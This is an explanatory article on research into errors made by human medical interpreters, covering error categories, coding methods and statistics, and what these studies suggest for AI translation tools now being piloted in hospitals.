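# What clinical interpreting error studies teach about AI as a medical language intermediary

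## Interpreted medical visits and the five kinds of error

A medical interpreter translates speech between a clinician and a patient who do not share a language. According to census figures cited in *Interpreter Use and Challenges in Primary Care* (Chen, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026), more than 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well", the usual test for limited English proficiency.

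Since the 1980s, researchers have recorded interpreted visits, compared what the clinician and patient said with what the interpreter passed on, and asked which differences could affect care. Most of these studies concern human interpreters, but hospitals have begun to give part of the job to AI intermediaries, software that translates by text or voice between a clinician and a patient who do not share a language. How far the older studies apply to this software depends on how similar its job is to a human interpreter's.

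### What happens in the room

In an ordinary interpreted visit, the doctor says a sentence or two and stops, and the interpreter repeats it in the patient's language. The patient answers and stops, and the interpreter repeats the answer in the doctor's language. Almost everything is said twice, and the doctor and the patient each understand only one of the two versions. Each stretch of speech that the interpreter hears and interprets is called an utterance.

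Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug and says, "Take one tablet twice a day with food, and stop if you get a rash," but the interpreter leaves out the warning about the rash. The doctor hears Spanish of roughly the right length, and the patient gets an instruction that sounds complete and sensible. If the doctor asks whether she understood, she will truthfully say yes.

Patients and doctors can catch some of these errors. A patient with limited English may recognize a number or the name of a drug. Some doctors know some of the patient's language, and an attentive doctor will be suspicious of an answer that doesn't fit the question. But these checks work best on errors that sound wrong, and the missing rash doesn't sound wrong to anybody. The only person who heard and understood both versions is the interpreter who made the error.

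### Speech, text and timing

The US interpreting council NCIHC (2025) defines interpretation as live, in speech or sign, and translation as turning written text in one language into written text in another. Hospitals and vendors often use the two terms interchangeably. A translator working on a discharge sheet can catch errors by rereading it, looking things up and giving it to a colleague before the patient sees it. An interpreter doesn't have that time, and no one can review the interpretation afterwards unless the visit was recorded.

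Interpreting can also be consecutive or simultaneous. A consecutive interpreter waits for the speaker to pause before interpreting, which is the traditional arrangement in clinics. A simultaneous interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking, as at international conferences.

*Eliminating language barriers for non-English-speaking patients* (1996), a randomized trial, compared two ways of interpreting the first visit after birth for 49 mothers and their babies. In some visits, the interpreter was in the room and worked consecutively. In the others, the interpreter sat elsewhere and worked simultaneously, through headsets that the doctor and the mother wore. With the headsets, doctors produced 10% more utterances and mothers 28% more. Inaccuracies fell by 13% in rendering the mothers' words and by 12% in rendering the doctors', though the confidence interval for the doctors' figure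 included zero. Mothers and doctors preferred the headsets, while the interpreters preferred to work consecutively in the room.

The trial changed the timing and the interpreter's location together, and the new service came with its own training in simultaneous technique, so the trial can't quite show that simultaneous interpreting is more accurate. Still, the result for the mothers is striking. The method of interpreting may affect how much a patient says, and comparing utterances with their renderings can't detect what a patient never got round to saying.

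### The five categories

In a 2003 study of Spanish-speaking families' visits to a pediatric clinic, Glenn Flores and colleagues counted about 31 interpreter errors per visit. They sorted the errors into five categories, which later studies also used. Here is each category applied to the doctor's sentence about the tablets.

| Error | Definition | What the patient hears, put back into English |
|---|---|---|
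| Omission | The interpreter does not pass on something a speaker said. | "Take one tablet twice a day with food." |
| Addition | The interpreter passes on something nobody said. | "Take one tablet twice a day with food and a glass of milk, and stop if you get a rash." |
| Substitution | The interpreter replaces something a speaker said with something different. | "Take two tablets twice a day with food, and stop if you get a rash." |
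| Editorializing | The interpreter gives a personal view as if a speaker had said it. | "Take one tablet twice a day with food, and stop if you get a rash, but you don't really need these." |
| False fluency | The interpreter uses a wrong word, or one that does not exist, in the target language. | "Take one tablet twice a day with food, and stop if you get a *rasho*." (There is no such word in Spanish.) |

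Someone who knows both languages can find omissions, additions and substitutions by comparing the two versions side by side. Editorializing and false fluency take more judgment. To call something editorializing, a coder has to decide that the extra words express the interpreter's opinion and are not just a clumsy attempt at what the doctor meant. False fluency can be similarly hard to distinguish from substitution. If the interpreter had said *rasguño*, a real Spanish word for a scratch, the patient would be watching for the wrong thing, but the transcript may not show whether this was a substitution or the interpreter did not know the word for rash.

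You also can't tell how much an error matters from its category. Leaving out "with food" and leaving out the rash warning are both omissions, but for many drugs only the missing rash warning would worry a doctor.

Flores and colleagues took four of their five categories from earlier work, chiefly Henri Barik's research on simultaneous interpreting around 1970, and added false fluency. In *A description of various types of omissions, additions and errors of translation*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, Barik (1994) describes how professionals, students and amateurs interpreted taped passages, working with English and French. He found that interpreters could depart from the original by omitting material, adding it, or substituting something that was not quite the same. He used the word "error" only for substitutions that differed greatly from the original. He then divided each of the three types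 further. Omissions, for example, could come from skipping a word, failing to understand a passage, falling behind the speaker, or running separate parts of the text together.

Editorializing is not among Barik's three general headings, which describe what happened to the material and not whose opinion the new material expresses. Barik's interpreters were also listening to a tape, so they could not answer a speaker's questions themselves, as interpreters in clinics sometimes answer the doctor's. A list that began with recorded passages has no obvious place for that behavior, which will matter again with software that can hold a conversation.

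### Who interprets now

Studies of interpreter error usually distinguish professional from ad hoc interpreters. Professional interpreters are paid to interpret and, in most studies, have been tested or trained for it, though the amount of training varies a lot between studies. Ad hoc interpreters are relatives, friends or staff members with no training in interpreting.

A survey by Chen and colleagues suggests that professional interpreters are not yet the norm in American medicine and that doctors still rely on patients' relatives. Between October 2024 and April 2025, the researchers sampled internal and family medicine physicians from a national register. They analyzed answers from 230 primary care doctors who had patients with limited English. They asked how often these doctors used professional interpreters in person, by telephone and by video, and how often they used bilingual relatives,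 clinical staff and administrative staff. They defined "regular" use as always or often.

By that standard, 50.4% of the doctors regularly used at least one type of professional interpreter, and 53.0% at least one type of ad hoc interpreter. The figures add up to more than 100%, so at least eight doctors regularly used both.

Regular use of professional interpreters varied widely with practice setting and years in practice. In private practice 28.4% of doctors regularly used them, compared with 67.6% in large medical groups and staff-model health maintenance organizations. The figure was 85.7% among doctors with ten years or less in practice and 29.5% among those with more than thirty. The association with years in practice remained after the researchers adjusted for setting, specialty and the other characteristics they recorded. A single survey can't show whether this is a lasting difference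 between generations of doctors or whether doctors use professional interpreters less as their careers go on.

Limited access is part of the reason so many doctors fall back on relatives and staff to interpret. In the survey, 78.3% of doctors said that logistical barriers, such as too little visit time or too few available interpreters, affected care at least sometimes. Almost as many, 77.8%, cited patients' own preferences, including patients who declined a professional or wanted a relative to interpret. A faster or cheaper service would ease the logistical barriers, but it is much less clear that it would address patients' preferences.

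A third option is to manage without an interpreter. Of the 230 doctors, 91 spoke with patients in a language other than English, and 22 of those rated their command of it as fair or poor. These doctors can make false fluency errors themselves.

Three in ten doctors in the survey also said that concerns about the accuracy of professional interpreting affected their care at least sometimes. Their concerns may well be justified, but doctors who do not speak the patient's language have little basis for judging an interpreter's accuracy, whether or not they reported concerns.

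Only 35.5% of eligible doctors responded, and they were describing their own conduct. If some of them adjusted their answers towards what they thought they should do, the true figure for ad hoc interpreting is higher than 53.0%. All six types of interpreter in the survey were human, so it did not measure doctors' use of translation apps.

### Software in the interpreter's place

AI intermediaries differ in how much they do. The simplest is a text translator, which takes a written document, such as discharge instructions, and returns it in another language. This is translation in the strict sense, and its great advantage is that someone who knows both languages can read the result before it reaches the patient, provided that the hospital employs such a person and gives them the time.

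A voice interpreter turns speech in one language into speech in another, often by chaining speech recognition, machine translation and a synthetic voice. It does the job of a consecutive interpreter on a phone, a tablet or a bedside screen. As with a human interpreter, the doctor is listening to a language he or she does not know.

Some language models also explain, summarize or answer, as well as interpret. The vendor's page for No Barrier's *AI Interpreting for Healthcare* describes a product that interprets the conversation, shows visual aids when complex medical terms come up, and writes a discharge summary in English and in the patient's language. Evaluators can check the interpreting utterance by utterance, as Barik checked his interpreters. The summary can't be checked the same way, because it is supposed to leave out most of what people said, so "omission" needs a different test there.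 Software that answers the patient itself is even less like an interpreter, because it has become one of the two parties to the conversation.

Hospitals and vendors do not agree on where AI language tools should be used. The California Health Care Foundation (CHCF, 2026) describes tests on preventive care reminders, education materials and notes for patients after discharge, and on routine administrative conversations between patients and AI agents. Pilot sites include Children's Hospital Los Angeles and Contra Costa Health System, and CHCF reports that they use the tools to support human interpreters, not replace them. In Australia, Monash Health plans a trial with the company Heidi and will keep professional interpreters for complex care and sensitive conversations (*Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals*). No Barrier, by contrast, recommends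 its product for "routine and complex encounters", including inpatient care, pharmacy and discharge.

St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, according to procurement documents reported in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (Mc Donagh, 2026). The vast majority of these assignments were in person, and most took less than an hour. In July 2026 the hospital was still collecting quotations for a technological alternative to use in urgent moments and in short appointments where patients answer quick questions about their medical history. These questions are clinical, and a patient's answer about allergies can decide which drug she gets.

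Stockport NHS Foundation Trust, in the north of England, already uses this kind of software daily. In 2025 it introduced CardMedic, which combines a library of clinically validated scripts with live interpreting in more than 200 languages. According to *Improved translation services at Stockport NHS shortlisted for national patient experience awards* (Granger, 2026), CardMedic now runs on 455 bedside devices across 20 wards, and community teams such as midwives and district nurses can also use it. More than 1,220 staff have registered, and staff have carried out over 5,700 live translations since the system was introduced.

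The trust's announcement does not specify whether a person or a machine does the live interpreting. Another NHS trust, The Hillingdon Hospitals, uses the same product. Its *Additional translation tool supports better patient care* describes the live function as machine translation of conversations between clinicians and patients, and adds that patients can still have an in-person interpreter if they want one. Stockport's live function presumably works the same way.

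Stockport's 5,700 uses of live translation are not comparable to Dublin's 9,382 interpreter assignments, because an assignment can last most of an hour, while a live translation might be a single request for water. The Stockport figure also does not measure accuracy. Granger reports favorable feedback from staff, who saw benefits for patients' understanding, reassurance and dignity. Staff can often see whether a patient is reassured, but like the doctor whose patient never heard about the rash, they may not know what a patient has missed.

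## How studies count and grade interpreter errors

Flores and colleagues judged that 63% of the errors in their 2003 study could have affected a child's care. In 2011, Jackson, Nguyen and colleagues reported a figure of 5% in *Alterations in Medical Interpretation During Routine Primary Care*. Both teams taped real visits, but the gap between the percentages doesn't show that the interpreters in the earlier study were more dangerous. The percentages have different denominators, and the teams used different thresholds for a serious error and chose visits of different difficulty.

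In all of these studies, researchers record a visit, transcribe it, mark each place where the interpreter departed from the original, categorize each departure, and judge whether it could have mattered. The choices they make at each step can change the results.

### From the visit to the transcript

Flores and colleagues taped 13 visits. Samples this small are normal in the field because this kind of work is slow. In *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters*, Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015) counted five earlier studies that had rigorously coded transcripts of interpreted visits, and four of them covered 16 visits or fewer.

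Researchers need consent to record, so interpreters know they are being recorded. In the study by Jackson and colleagues, the interpreter read the consent form aloud to the patient before the visit began. Some interpreters very likely take more care than usual when recorded. Patients who agree to be recorded may also differ from those who refuse. Half of the Somali patients the team approached refused, compared with fewer than 10% in the other language groups. Audio recordings also miss anything people do without speaking, such as nodding or pointing to where it hurts.

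Researchers then transcribe the recordings. Flores and colleagues and Nápoles and colleagues studied only Spanish. Nápoles and colleagues used four bilingual coders, who read the transcripts and went back to the tapes when needed. A team that studies several languages can't easily find coders for each, so it may have the non-English speech translated before coding. Jackson and colleagues used trained interpreters who had not taken part in the visits to do this. Pham and colleagues did the same in their 2008 study of family conferences in intensive care. According to Pallimed's *Alterations of content of family meetings by medical interpreters* (2008), a summary for palliative care clinicians, the team hired certified interpreters who did not know the interpreters on the tapes, then checked their translations for accuracy.

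Researchers then judge the interpreter against the new translation. That translation can also contain mistakes, although its translators could stop and replay the tape, which nobody in the clinic could do.

Translating everything into English also makes false fluency hard to see. If an interpreter tells a patient to watch for a *rasho*, a translator who guesses the meaning may write "rash", and a coder who reads only the English will find nothing wrong. This may be why Pham's team and Jackson and colleagues had no category for false fluency, while the two teams that worked only with Spanish did.

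### Marking the departures

Coders then need a rule for what counts as an error. Flores and colleagues did not count it as an error when an interpreter replaced an idiom with an equivalent or explained a cultural point. This is sensible, because a count of mismatched words would penalize the best interpreters. If a doctor says a child is "under the weather" and the interpreter says in Spanish that the child is a little ill, the interpreter has done the job well. But the rule also requires coders to decide whether a change was a legitimate way of conveying the meaning, and they will sometimes disagree.

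Other teams count "alterations", which are any changes of content, including harmless and helpful ones. An alteration rate will therefore tend to be higher than an error rate for the same visit.

Studies also differ in how they count errors that occur together. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a patient who reported that one eye was "gooey" and itched. The interpreter told the doctor that the eyes were a little itchy, a little blurry and "a little distressed". The researchers found that the interpreter had made three changes, dropping the discharge, adding blurred vision and turning the itching into distress. Nápoles and colleagues would have counted the same passage as one error, because they coded only the most serious error in each stretch of speech. They describe stretches with more than one error as infrequent, so the rule probably lowered their total only a little.

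A list of errors doesn't show how much the interpreter got right. Thirty errors in a visit might be a poor performance or a rather good one, depending on how much people said. Laws and colleagues dealt with this in *A new method for evaluating the quality of medical interpretation* (2004). They recorded 13 Spanish-speaking families in the pediatric clinics of an urban teaching hospital and divided each transcript into segments to code, each a continuous stretch of dialogue in a single language. Laws also co-wrote the 2003 study by Flores and colleagues, which had the same number of visits in the same kind of clinic. The two papers may well use the same recordings, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence without a check.

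Nápoles and colleagues adopted Laws's idea of a code for accurate interpreting. They started a new "text unit" whenever a speaker paused after a statement or someone else began to speak, and coded each unit as accurate or as containing a particular error. They gave a separate code to questions interpreters asked to make sure they had understood, and counted these as accurate. Jackson and colleagues counted by utterance, which could range from a single word to a few sentences.

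### Sorting them into categories

The error categories are less standard than they look. Omission is the easiest to compare across studies, and the results agree fairly well. Omissions made up 52% of errors in Flores's study and 65% in the one by Nápoles and colleagues. Jackson and colleagues, who called them deletions, counted 16 for every 100 utterances, about half of all alterations.

Studies define editorializing much less consistently. Flores and colleagues reserved the label for an interpreter's own opinions, but Pham's team, as Pallimed explains, used it for any passage that combined at least two of omission, addition and substitution. A more recent study of Hmong patients, *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians*, describes editorializing as interpreters inserting their own interpretations of what people said. The muddled report about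 the itchy eye would count as editorializing under Pham's definition but as three other errors under Flores's. So when Pallimed lists editorializing among the most common alterations in intensive care, this does not mean that interpreters there often added their own opinions.

Studies can also classify the same behavior differently. In one visit that Jackson and colleagues recorded, a doctor asked a patient, "What do you mean by cold?", and the interpreter replied directly, in English, that it was a bit of a runny nose. The researchers coded this as editorializing. Nápoles and colleagues found enough similar cases to create a sixth error category, for interpreters who answer for a patient or clinician instead of passing on the question.

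Nápoles and colleagues' example of false fluency could equally be classed as a substitution. An interpreter relaying a blood pressure of 100 over 60 stumbled over the second number and told the patient, in Spanish, that it was 100 over 610 and normal. The interpreter presumably knew the Spanish for sixty, so the error probably didn't come from a gap in vocabulary.

How a study labels errors has little effect on its overall error rate, because each error counts once whatever its label. But the labels matter a great deal when comparing how common each kind of error is in two studies, or in a person and a machine.

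### Judging what could affect care

Flores and colleagues then asked of each error whether it had changed, or could have changed, any of five things:

- the history of the present illness
- the past medical history
- tests or treatment
- the parent's understanding of the child's condition
- plans for future visits, including referrals

One was enough, so the test is easy to pass, and it gives a yes-or-no answer. Leaving out the rash warning clearly passes, but leaving out "with food" probably would too.

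Jackson and colleagues used a similar definition, with history, diagnosis, treatment plan and patient education as examples, and added that the change had to be "non-trivial". Two internists decided which changes qualified and separated those that would help the doctor and patient understand each other from those that would mislead them.

Nápoles and colleagues graded errors by severity, using a scale adapted from a 2007 study by Francesca Gany and colleagues. The original scale had five levels: clinically insignificant, mildly significant, moderately significant, highly significant and potentially life threatening. Nápoles and colleagues dropped the top level because they saw no errors that severe.

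Two of their examples show how the grades work. A patient said that he was short of breath but that his chest did not hurt, and the interpreter told the doctor that he had chest pain. The coders, both internists, rated this error moderately significant. In the other, a doctor said that a patient could take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter said every four. That could raise the daily dose of acetaminophen from four grams to six, and the coders rated the error highly significant. Flores's test would simply count both errors, along with many far milder ones, as having a potential consequence.

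According to Pallimed, Pham's team used a different standard, judging alterations against the goals of a family conference. These include sharing accurate information, building rapport, learning what the patient values and settling the aims of treatment. An interpreter who softens a doctor's harsh phrase may leave the medical facts unchanged but still affect the rapport between doctor and family. Pham's test could catch that, while a test based on history, diagnosis and treatment would probably miss it.

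All of these are judgments about what an error might do. The coders did not check what happened to patients afterward, such as whether any took too much Tylenol, so even a high rate of potential consequences does not measure how often patients were harmed.

### Whether two coders agree

If the judgments are partly subjective, another person might not make the same ones. Flores and colleagues tested this on two of their 13 transcripts, and agreement was not very good at first. The coders agreed on only 60% of the errors, and their kappa for whether an error had a potential consequence was 0.57.

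Kappa measures how much coders agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each coder judged that 63% of errors had a potential consequence, they would agree 53% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.57 would mean that they actually agreed about 80% of the time. They would then disagree about whether one in five of the errors they had both identified had a potential consequence.

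The researchers refined their definitions, recoded the same two transcripts and reached an agreement of 0.99. One coder then handled the other eleven.

The figure of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the coders had already worked through these two transcripts and discussed where they differed. The second round therefore partly tested their memory of those decisions. A fresh transcript would have been a better test of the new definitions. Because one person coded most of the data, any tendency of that person to be strict or lenient would affect nearly the whole result. I would not read much into the difference between 63% and, say, 55%.

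Later teams did somewhat better but also left gaps. In Jackson and colleagues' study, at least one physician and one research associate coded every transcript. The two internists separately coded two visits to check their judgments of clinical significance and agreed completely, but at the study's average rate, two visits would contain only about eleven significant changes. Nápoles and colleagues blinded coders to the type of interpreter used in each visit, and all four coders settled disagreements by discussion. Discussion probably makes the final coding more careful, but readers can't tell from a consensus how often the coders initially disagreed.

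Coding thousands of stretches of speech can also make a study look larger than it is, because errors by the same interpreter are not independent. Jackson and colleagues found 56 alterations per 100 utterances in Mandarin, far more than in any other language, but all three Mandarin visits had the same interpreter. They sensibly left Mandarin out of their comparisons between languages. Nápoles and colleagues did not track which interpreter worked at which visit, so they could not separate one interpreter's habits from the general error rate.

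### Putting the results on the same footing

Flores and colleagues found 396 errors in the 13 visits they studied, and they judged that about 19 errors per visit had a potential consequence. The same 396 errors come to about 8 per 1,000 words, and those of potential consequence to about 5 per 1,000. Counting errors per visit therefore makes the same interpreting look much worse than counting them per word.

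Jackson and colleagues studied 38 routine visits to a primary care clinic in Seattle, in Cantonese, Mandarin, Somali, Spanish and Vietnamese. An average visit had 112.7 utterances and 34.7 alterations, and dividing alterations by utterances gives the published rate of 31%. The researchers describe this as the share of utterances that contained an alteration, but that share must be somewhat lower, because one utterance can contain several alterations, as the one about the itchy eye did.

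The paper's abstract reports that 5% of alterations were clinically significant, but the detailed results show that the figure is 5% of *utterances*, with Mandarin excluded. There were about 31 alterations per 100 utterances, and 5 of them were clinically significant, so the share of alterations that were significant was about 16% (5 divided by 31), roughly three times the figure in the abstract.

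The paper's own comparison with Flores has the same problem. Jackson and colleagues describe their 5% rate as an order of magnitude smaller than Flores's, even when they count only his trained interpreters, whose rate was 53%. But this compares a share of utterances with a share of errors. As a share of errors, Jackson's figure is 16%, so the rate for Flores's trained interpreters is about three times as high.

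Nápoles and colleagues coded 2,944 text units from 32 visits to a public hospital clinic in California, most of them with trained interpreters. They found 871 errors, so 30% of units were wrong, almost the same as in Seattle. They rated 7.1% of the errors, about 62, as moderately or highly significant. That is 2% of text units, or roughly two errors a visit.

They remark that their rate of clinically significant errors with professional interpreters was similar to the one in Seattle. But as a share of errors or alterations, the Seattle rate was 16%, more than twice their 7%. The rates look similar if one compares their 7% with the 5% in the Seattle study's abstract.

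The 7.1% is far below Flores's 63% because it leaves out every error that the coders considered mildly significant. The denominator doesn't explain the gap, since both figures are shares of errors. Nápoles and colleagues don't give the share of mild errors, but it can be worked out from their average rating. They scored errors from 1 (insignificant) to 4 (highly significant), and the average was 1.67, or 0.67 above the minimum. If the 7.1% of errors all scored 3, they contributed 0.14 of that 0.67. The remaining 0.53 must have come from errors that scored 2, so about 53% of errors were mildly significant and about 60% were at least mildly significant. If the serious errors all scored 4 instead, the total would be 53%, but the published spread of the ratings fits the first assumption much better.

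About 60% of the errors in the California clinic were at least mildly significant, and 63% of those in Flores's study had a potential consequence. I think this is the most useful comparison in the set because it suggests that the two teams found similar results despite headline figures of 7% and 63%. It assumes that "mildly significant" means roughly what Flores and colleagues meant by a potential consequence. The teams also studied different patients, adults in the California clinic and children in Flores's study.

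| Study | Errors or alterations per visit | Published figure | Share of errors or alterations | Number per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores and colleagues, potential consequence | 30.5 | 63% of errors | 63% | 19 |
| Jackson and colleagues, clinically significant | 34.7 | 5% of utterances | 16% | 5 to 6 |
| Nápoles and colleagues, moderately or highly significant | 27.2 | 7.1% of errors | 7.1% | 2 |
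| Nápoles and colleagues, at least mildly significant | 27.2 | not published | about 60% | 16 |

The second column of the table varies much less than the others, with all three teams finding around 30 errors or alterations a visit. Flores's team later found about 33 a visit in two pediatric emergency departments, based on the totals in KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps*. Some of this agreement must be coincidence, since the visits differed in length. The Seattle visits lasted 12 to 17 minutes. At 150 words a minute, which is only a guess, a 15-minute visit would have about 2,250 words and around 15 alterations per 1,000 words. That is nearly twice Flores's density of errors, although the Seattle study is usually quoted for its low rate.

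The Seattle figure of 16% is well below the 60% in California, even though both studies took place in adult primary care. The visits were probably not fully comparable, because more than a quarter of the California patients were seeing their clinician for the first time, while Jackson and colleagues chose only patients who already knew their doctor. If the visits were comparable, the requirement that a change be "non-trivial" must have set a cut-off somewhere between mild and moderate.

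Results still vary with a fixed set of categories and a single denominator. In the emergency department study of 57 visits, only 18% of errors had a potential consequence. In another emergency department study, *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, involving Azeri and Persian, the raters considered about half of the errors important. One likely reason is the mix of trained and untrained interpreters.

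### Harder visits

Jackson and colleagues deliberately studied easy visits to establish a baseline. All the interpreters had worked at the medical center for at least five years, passed state language tests and taken a 40-hour course. The patients had common chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The researchers excluded cancer, psychiatric illness, domestic violence and end-of-life care, along with any visit where the patient had new symptoms or the doctor planned a difficult conversation. They say their approach underestimates the rate of alterations in less predictable visits.

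At the other extreme, Pham and colleagues analyzed ten conferences in two Washington state hospitals, taken from a larger project on meetings where doctors and families were likely to discuss the end of life. *How effective is communication in the ICU*, a commentary on the study, reports 70 family members. The interpreters altered 55% of exchanges, and 78% of the alterations were potentially significant. Pallimed adds that almost all the significant ones worked against the goals of the conference, and that an average of 16 per conference could have affected decisions about treatment.

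Some of these alterations were serious. One doctor, unable to answer a question, explained that the cancer was progressing very rapidly. The interpreter told the family that the doctor didn't know "because it starts gradually". Another doctor asked a woman whether she and her husband had ever talked about what he would want in this situation. The interpreter asked whether they had talked about what was awaiting him. The family could have answered that question sensibly without the doctor learning the patient's wishes.

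The difficulty of the conversation may not explain the whole gap between Pham's 78% and the 16% from Seattle, because Pham's test of significance was also broader and included rapport. A closer comparison is between Pham's 16 alterations per conference that could affect treatment and the five or six significant changes in a Seattle visit. Pham's figure is about three times as high, but part of that may be because family conferences last longer. Pallimed also advises against relying too heavily on the exact numbers, given the small sample and the subjective judgments, and I agree.

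The interpreters differed too. Jackson and colleagues point out that those in the intensive care study came from an agency, while their own were hospital employees. In *Alterations in Spanish Language Interpretation During Pediatric Critical Care Family Meetings*, Sinow, Corso and colleagues (2017) studied nine intensive care meetings with hospital-employed interpreters and found alterations in 56% of utterances, almost exactly Pham's rate. Nine meetings is a small sample, but the result makes the type of employment a less likely explanation for the higher rate in intensive care, and the nature of the conversation a more likely one.

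Sinow and colleagues also found that longer utterances were more likely to contain alterations. One reason is memory, because an interpreter who has to hold a whole paragraph will lose some of it. Another is that a longer utterance contains more words that could be altered. If an interpreter has a 3% chance of altering each word, an utterance of 12 words has a 31% chance of containing an alteration, and an utterance of 26 words has a 55% chance. Real alterations don't fall evenly across words, but the example shows that an interpreter with the same accuracy per word could produce both the low rate of a routine visit and the high rate of an intensive care conference if the doctors in intensive care spoke for longer before they paused.

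Pham and colleagues advise doctors to speak slowly and use short sentences. This is probably good advice, since the interpreter has less to remember at once. But the number of alterations per utterance would fall even if the interpreter still altered the same share of the words, because each utterance would be shorter. To find out whether the advice had worked, researchers would also need to count the words.

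## Errors by trained and untrained interpreters, and the harm that follows

The professional interpreters in the Seattle and California clinics had passed language tests and taken a 40-hour course. Many patients have only a daughter or a nurse who speaks some Spanish to interpret for them, or nobody at all. A few teams have compared these arrangements directly. Professionals generally did better, but by widely varying margins and sometimes in unexpected ways.

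### Training and errors in two emergency departments

The largest of these comparisons is *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores, Abreu and colleagues, 2012). Over 30 months, the researchers taped 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest pediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Twenty visits had professional interpreters, 27 had ad hoc interpreters and 10 had no interpreter. The researchers counted 1,884 errors and judged that 18% had a potential clinical consequence. In Physician's Weekly, Flores gives the example of mistaking teaspoons of medicine for tablespoons, which would triple the dose.

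Errors with a potential consequence made up 12% of errors with professional interpreters, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter. These percentages don't show who made the most errors, but the overall figure of 18% is only possible if professionals made around 37% of them. Professionals interpreted 35% of the visits, so they made about as many errors per visit as everyone else, roughly 35. They made fewer errors with a potential consequence, about four per visit compared with about seven. These estimates are approximate because the published percentages are rounded, but rounding isn't enough to make the professionals' total small.

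Among the professionals, training was associated with a much larger difference. Those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, compared with 33 for those with less. Only 2% of the well-trained interpreters' errors had a potential consequence, against 12% of the others'. Multiplying these figures gives about one such error every four visits for a well-trained interpreter, and about four per visit for a less trained one. Years of experience made no detectable difference.

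Flores and colleagues conclude that requiring 100 hours of training might greatly reduce interpreter errors and their consequences. They may be right, but the evidence is limited. The rate was 12% both for all professionals and for the less trained ones, which is possible only if the well-trained interpreters made at most about a tenth of the professionals' errors. At a typical 12 errors a visit, they would have covered no more than four or five of the 20 visits. With so few visits, it is hard to separate the effect of the training from the habits of the particular interpreters who had taken it.

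Flores's 2003 study also found a lower rate for hospital interpreters than for ad hoc ones, but both rates were much higher, at 53% and 77%. Some later papers describe those hospital interpreters as trained, but they had little or no training. Better training cannot fully explain why the professional rate fell from 53% to 12% in the 2012 study, because the ad hoc rate fell almost as steeply, from 77% to 22%, and ad hoc interpreters had no training in either study. Something else must have changed, perhaps the kind of visit or the coders' threshold for a consequence. It is safer to compare interpreters within each study. The ad hoc rate was about one and a half times the professional rate in 2003 and nearly twice the professional rate in 2012.

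One of the ad hoc interpreters in the 2003 study was an 11-year-old girl interpreting at a sibling's visit. *Language Barrier* (Flores, 2006), a commentary for the US government's patient-safety agency, reports that she made 58 errors, 84% of which had a potential consequence. Her potentially consequential errors were about a fifth of the total across the 13 visits. Leaving her out would lower the ad hoc figure only to about 73%, so her errors do not explain the gap.

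### Relatives in a primary care clinic

Nápoles and colleagues found that ad hoc interpreters got 54% of text units wrong, compared with 25% for professionals in person and 23% for professionals by video. The same staff interpreters worked in person and by video, so video itself seems to have done little harm to accuracy. The comparison with ad hoc interpreters is less reliable because it rests on five visits, in which four adult children and a nurse interpreted.

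Omissions and answering for the patient or clinician account for the whole gap between ad hoc and professional interpreters. Ad hoc interpreters left something out in 33% of text units, compared with 16% for professionals, and answered for someone in 16%, compared with 1%. Their rates of substitution and false fluency were no higher than the professionals', and if anything slightly lower. These relatives mostly knew the words, but they took part in a conversation they were supposed to relay. A daughter, for example, may understandably answer when the doctor asks about a pain she has been hearing about all week.

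The paper's statistics need correcting before anyone quotes them. It reports "odds ratios" of −1.25 for in-person professionals and −1.05 for video, each compared with ad hoc interpreters. The odds of an error are the probability of making one divided by the probability of not making one, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, so it can't be negative. The published figures must be natural logarithms of odds ratios.

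The raw counts support this reading. Ad hoc interpreters got 321 text units wrong and 269 right, for error odds of 1.19. In-person professionals got 129 wrong and 389 right, for odds of 0.33. Dividing 0.33 by 1.19 gives an odds ratio of 0.28, whose logarithm, −1.28, is very close to the published figure. Converted from logarithms, the paper's adjusted odds ratios are 0.29 for in-person professionals and 0.35 for video, so the odds of an error with a professional were about a third of the odds with an ad hoc interpreter.

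The correction matters more for serious errors, those that coders rated moderately or highly significant. The paper reports −0.06 for in-person professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.05 to 0.92, and describes their odds as "significantly lower" than those of ad hoc interpreters. Zero means no difference on a logarithmic scale, and the interval extends well to either side of it. Converted, the odds ratio is 0.94, with an interval from 0.35 to 2.5, so the result is compatible with professionals having about a third of ad hoc interpreters' odds of a serious error, or two and a half times those odds.

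This doesn't make relatives as safe as professionals. Before adjustment, the coders rated 8% of ad hoc interpreters' errors as serious, against 3% for professionals in person and 7% by video. But relatives made about 64 errors a visit and professionals about 20, which works out at roughly five serious errors a visit with an ad hoc interpreter and just over one with a professional. A single talkative relative could account for much of the difference, so these figures are rough at best.

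The clinicians in the room seem not to have noticed that ad hoc interpreters did worse. They rated interpreting quality on a five-point scale, giving ad hoc interpreters an average of 3.5, professionals by video 3.4 and professionals in person 3.1, differences that chance could easily explain. Two internists later rated the same visits from transcripts, without knowing who had interpreted. They gave ad hoc interpreters 1.6 for conveying what the clinician meant, compared with 3.0 for professionals in person and 3.2 for professionals by video.

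### Relatives in cancer clinics and in Tehran

Relatives did better in a study of cancer care. For *Interpretation in consultations with immigrant patients with cancer*, Butow, Goldstein and colleagues (2011) taped the first two consultations of patients who spoke Arabic, Cantonese, Mandarin or Greek and had newly diagnosed, incurable cancer. Interpreters took part in 49 consultations. Of these interpreters, 43% were relatives and 35% were professionals, and in 18% of cases a relative and a professional shared the work.

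Professional interpreters gave an equivalent of the original 65% of the time, compared with 50% for relatives. The paper's abstract gives a P value of .02 for this difference but also reports no significant difference between types of interpreter, perhaps after some adjustment, so the gap is best treated as suggestive. Butow and colleagues judged that 70% of the departures from the original were harmless or even helpful. About 10% could have caused a misunderstanding, 5% made the speaker sound more authoritarian, and 3% conveyed more certainty than the speaker had expressed. They conclude that relatives may still have a role.

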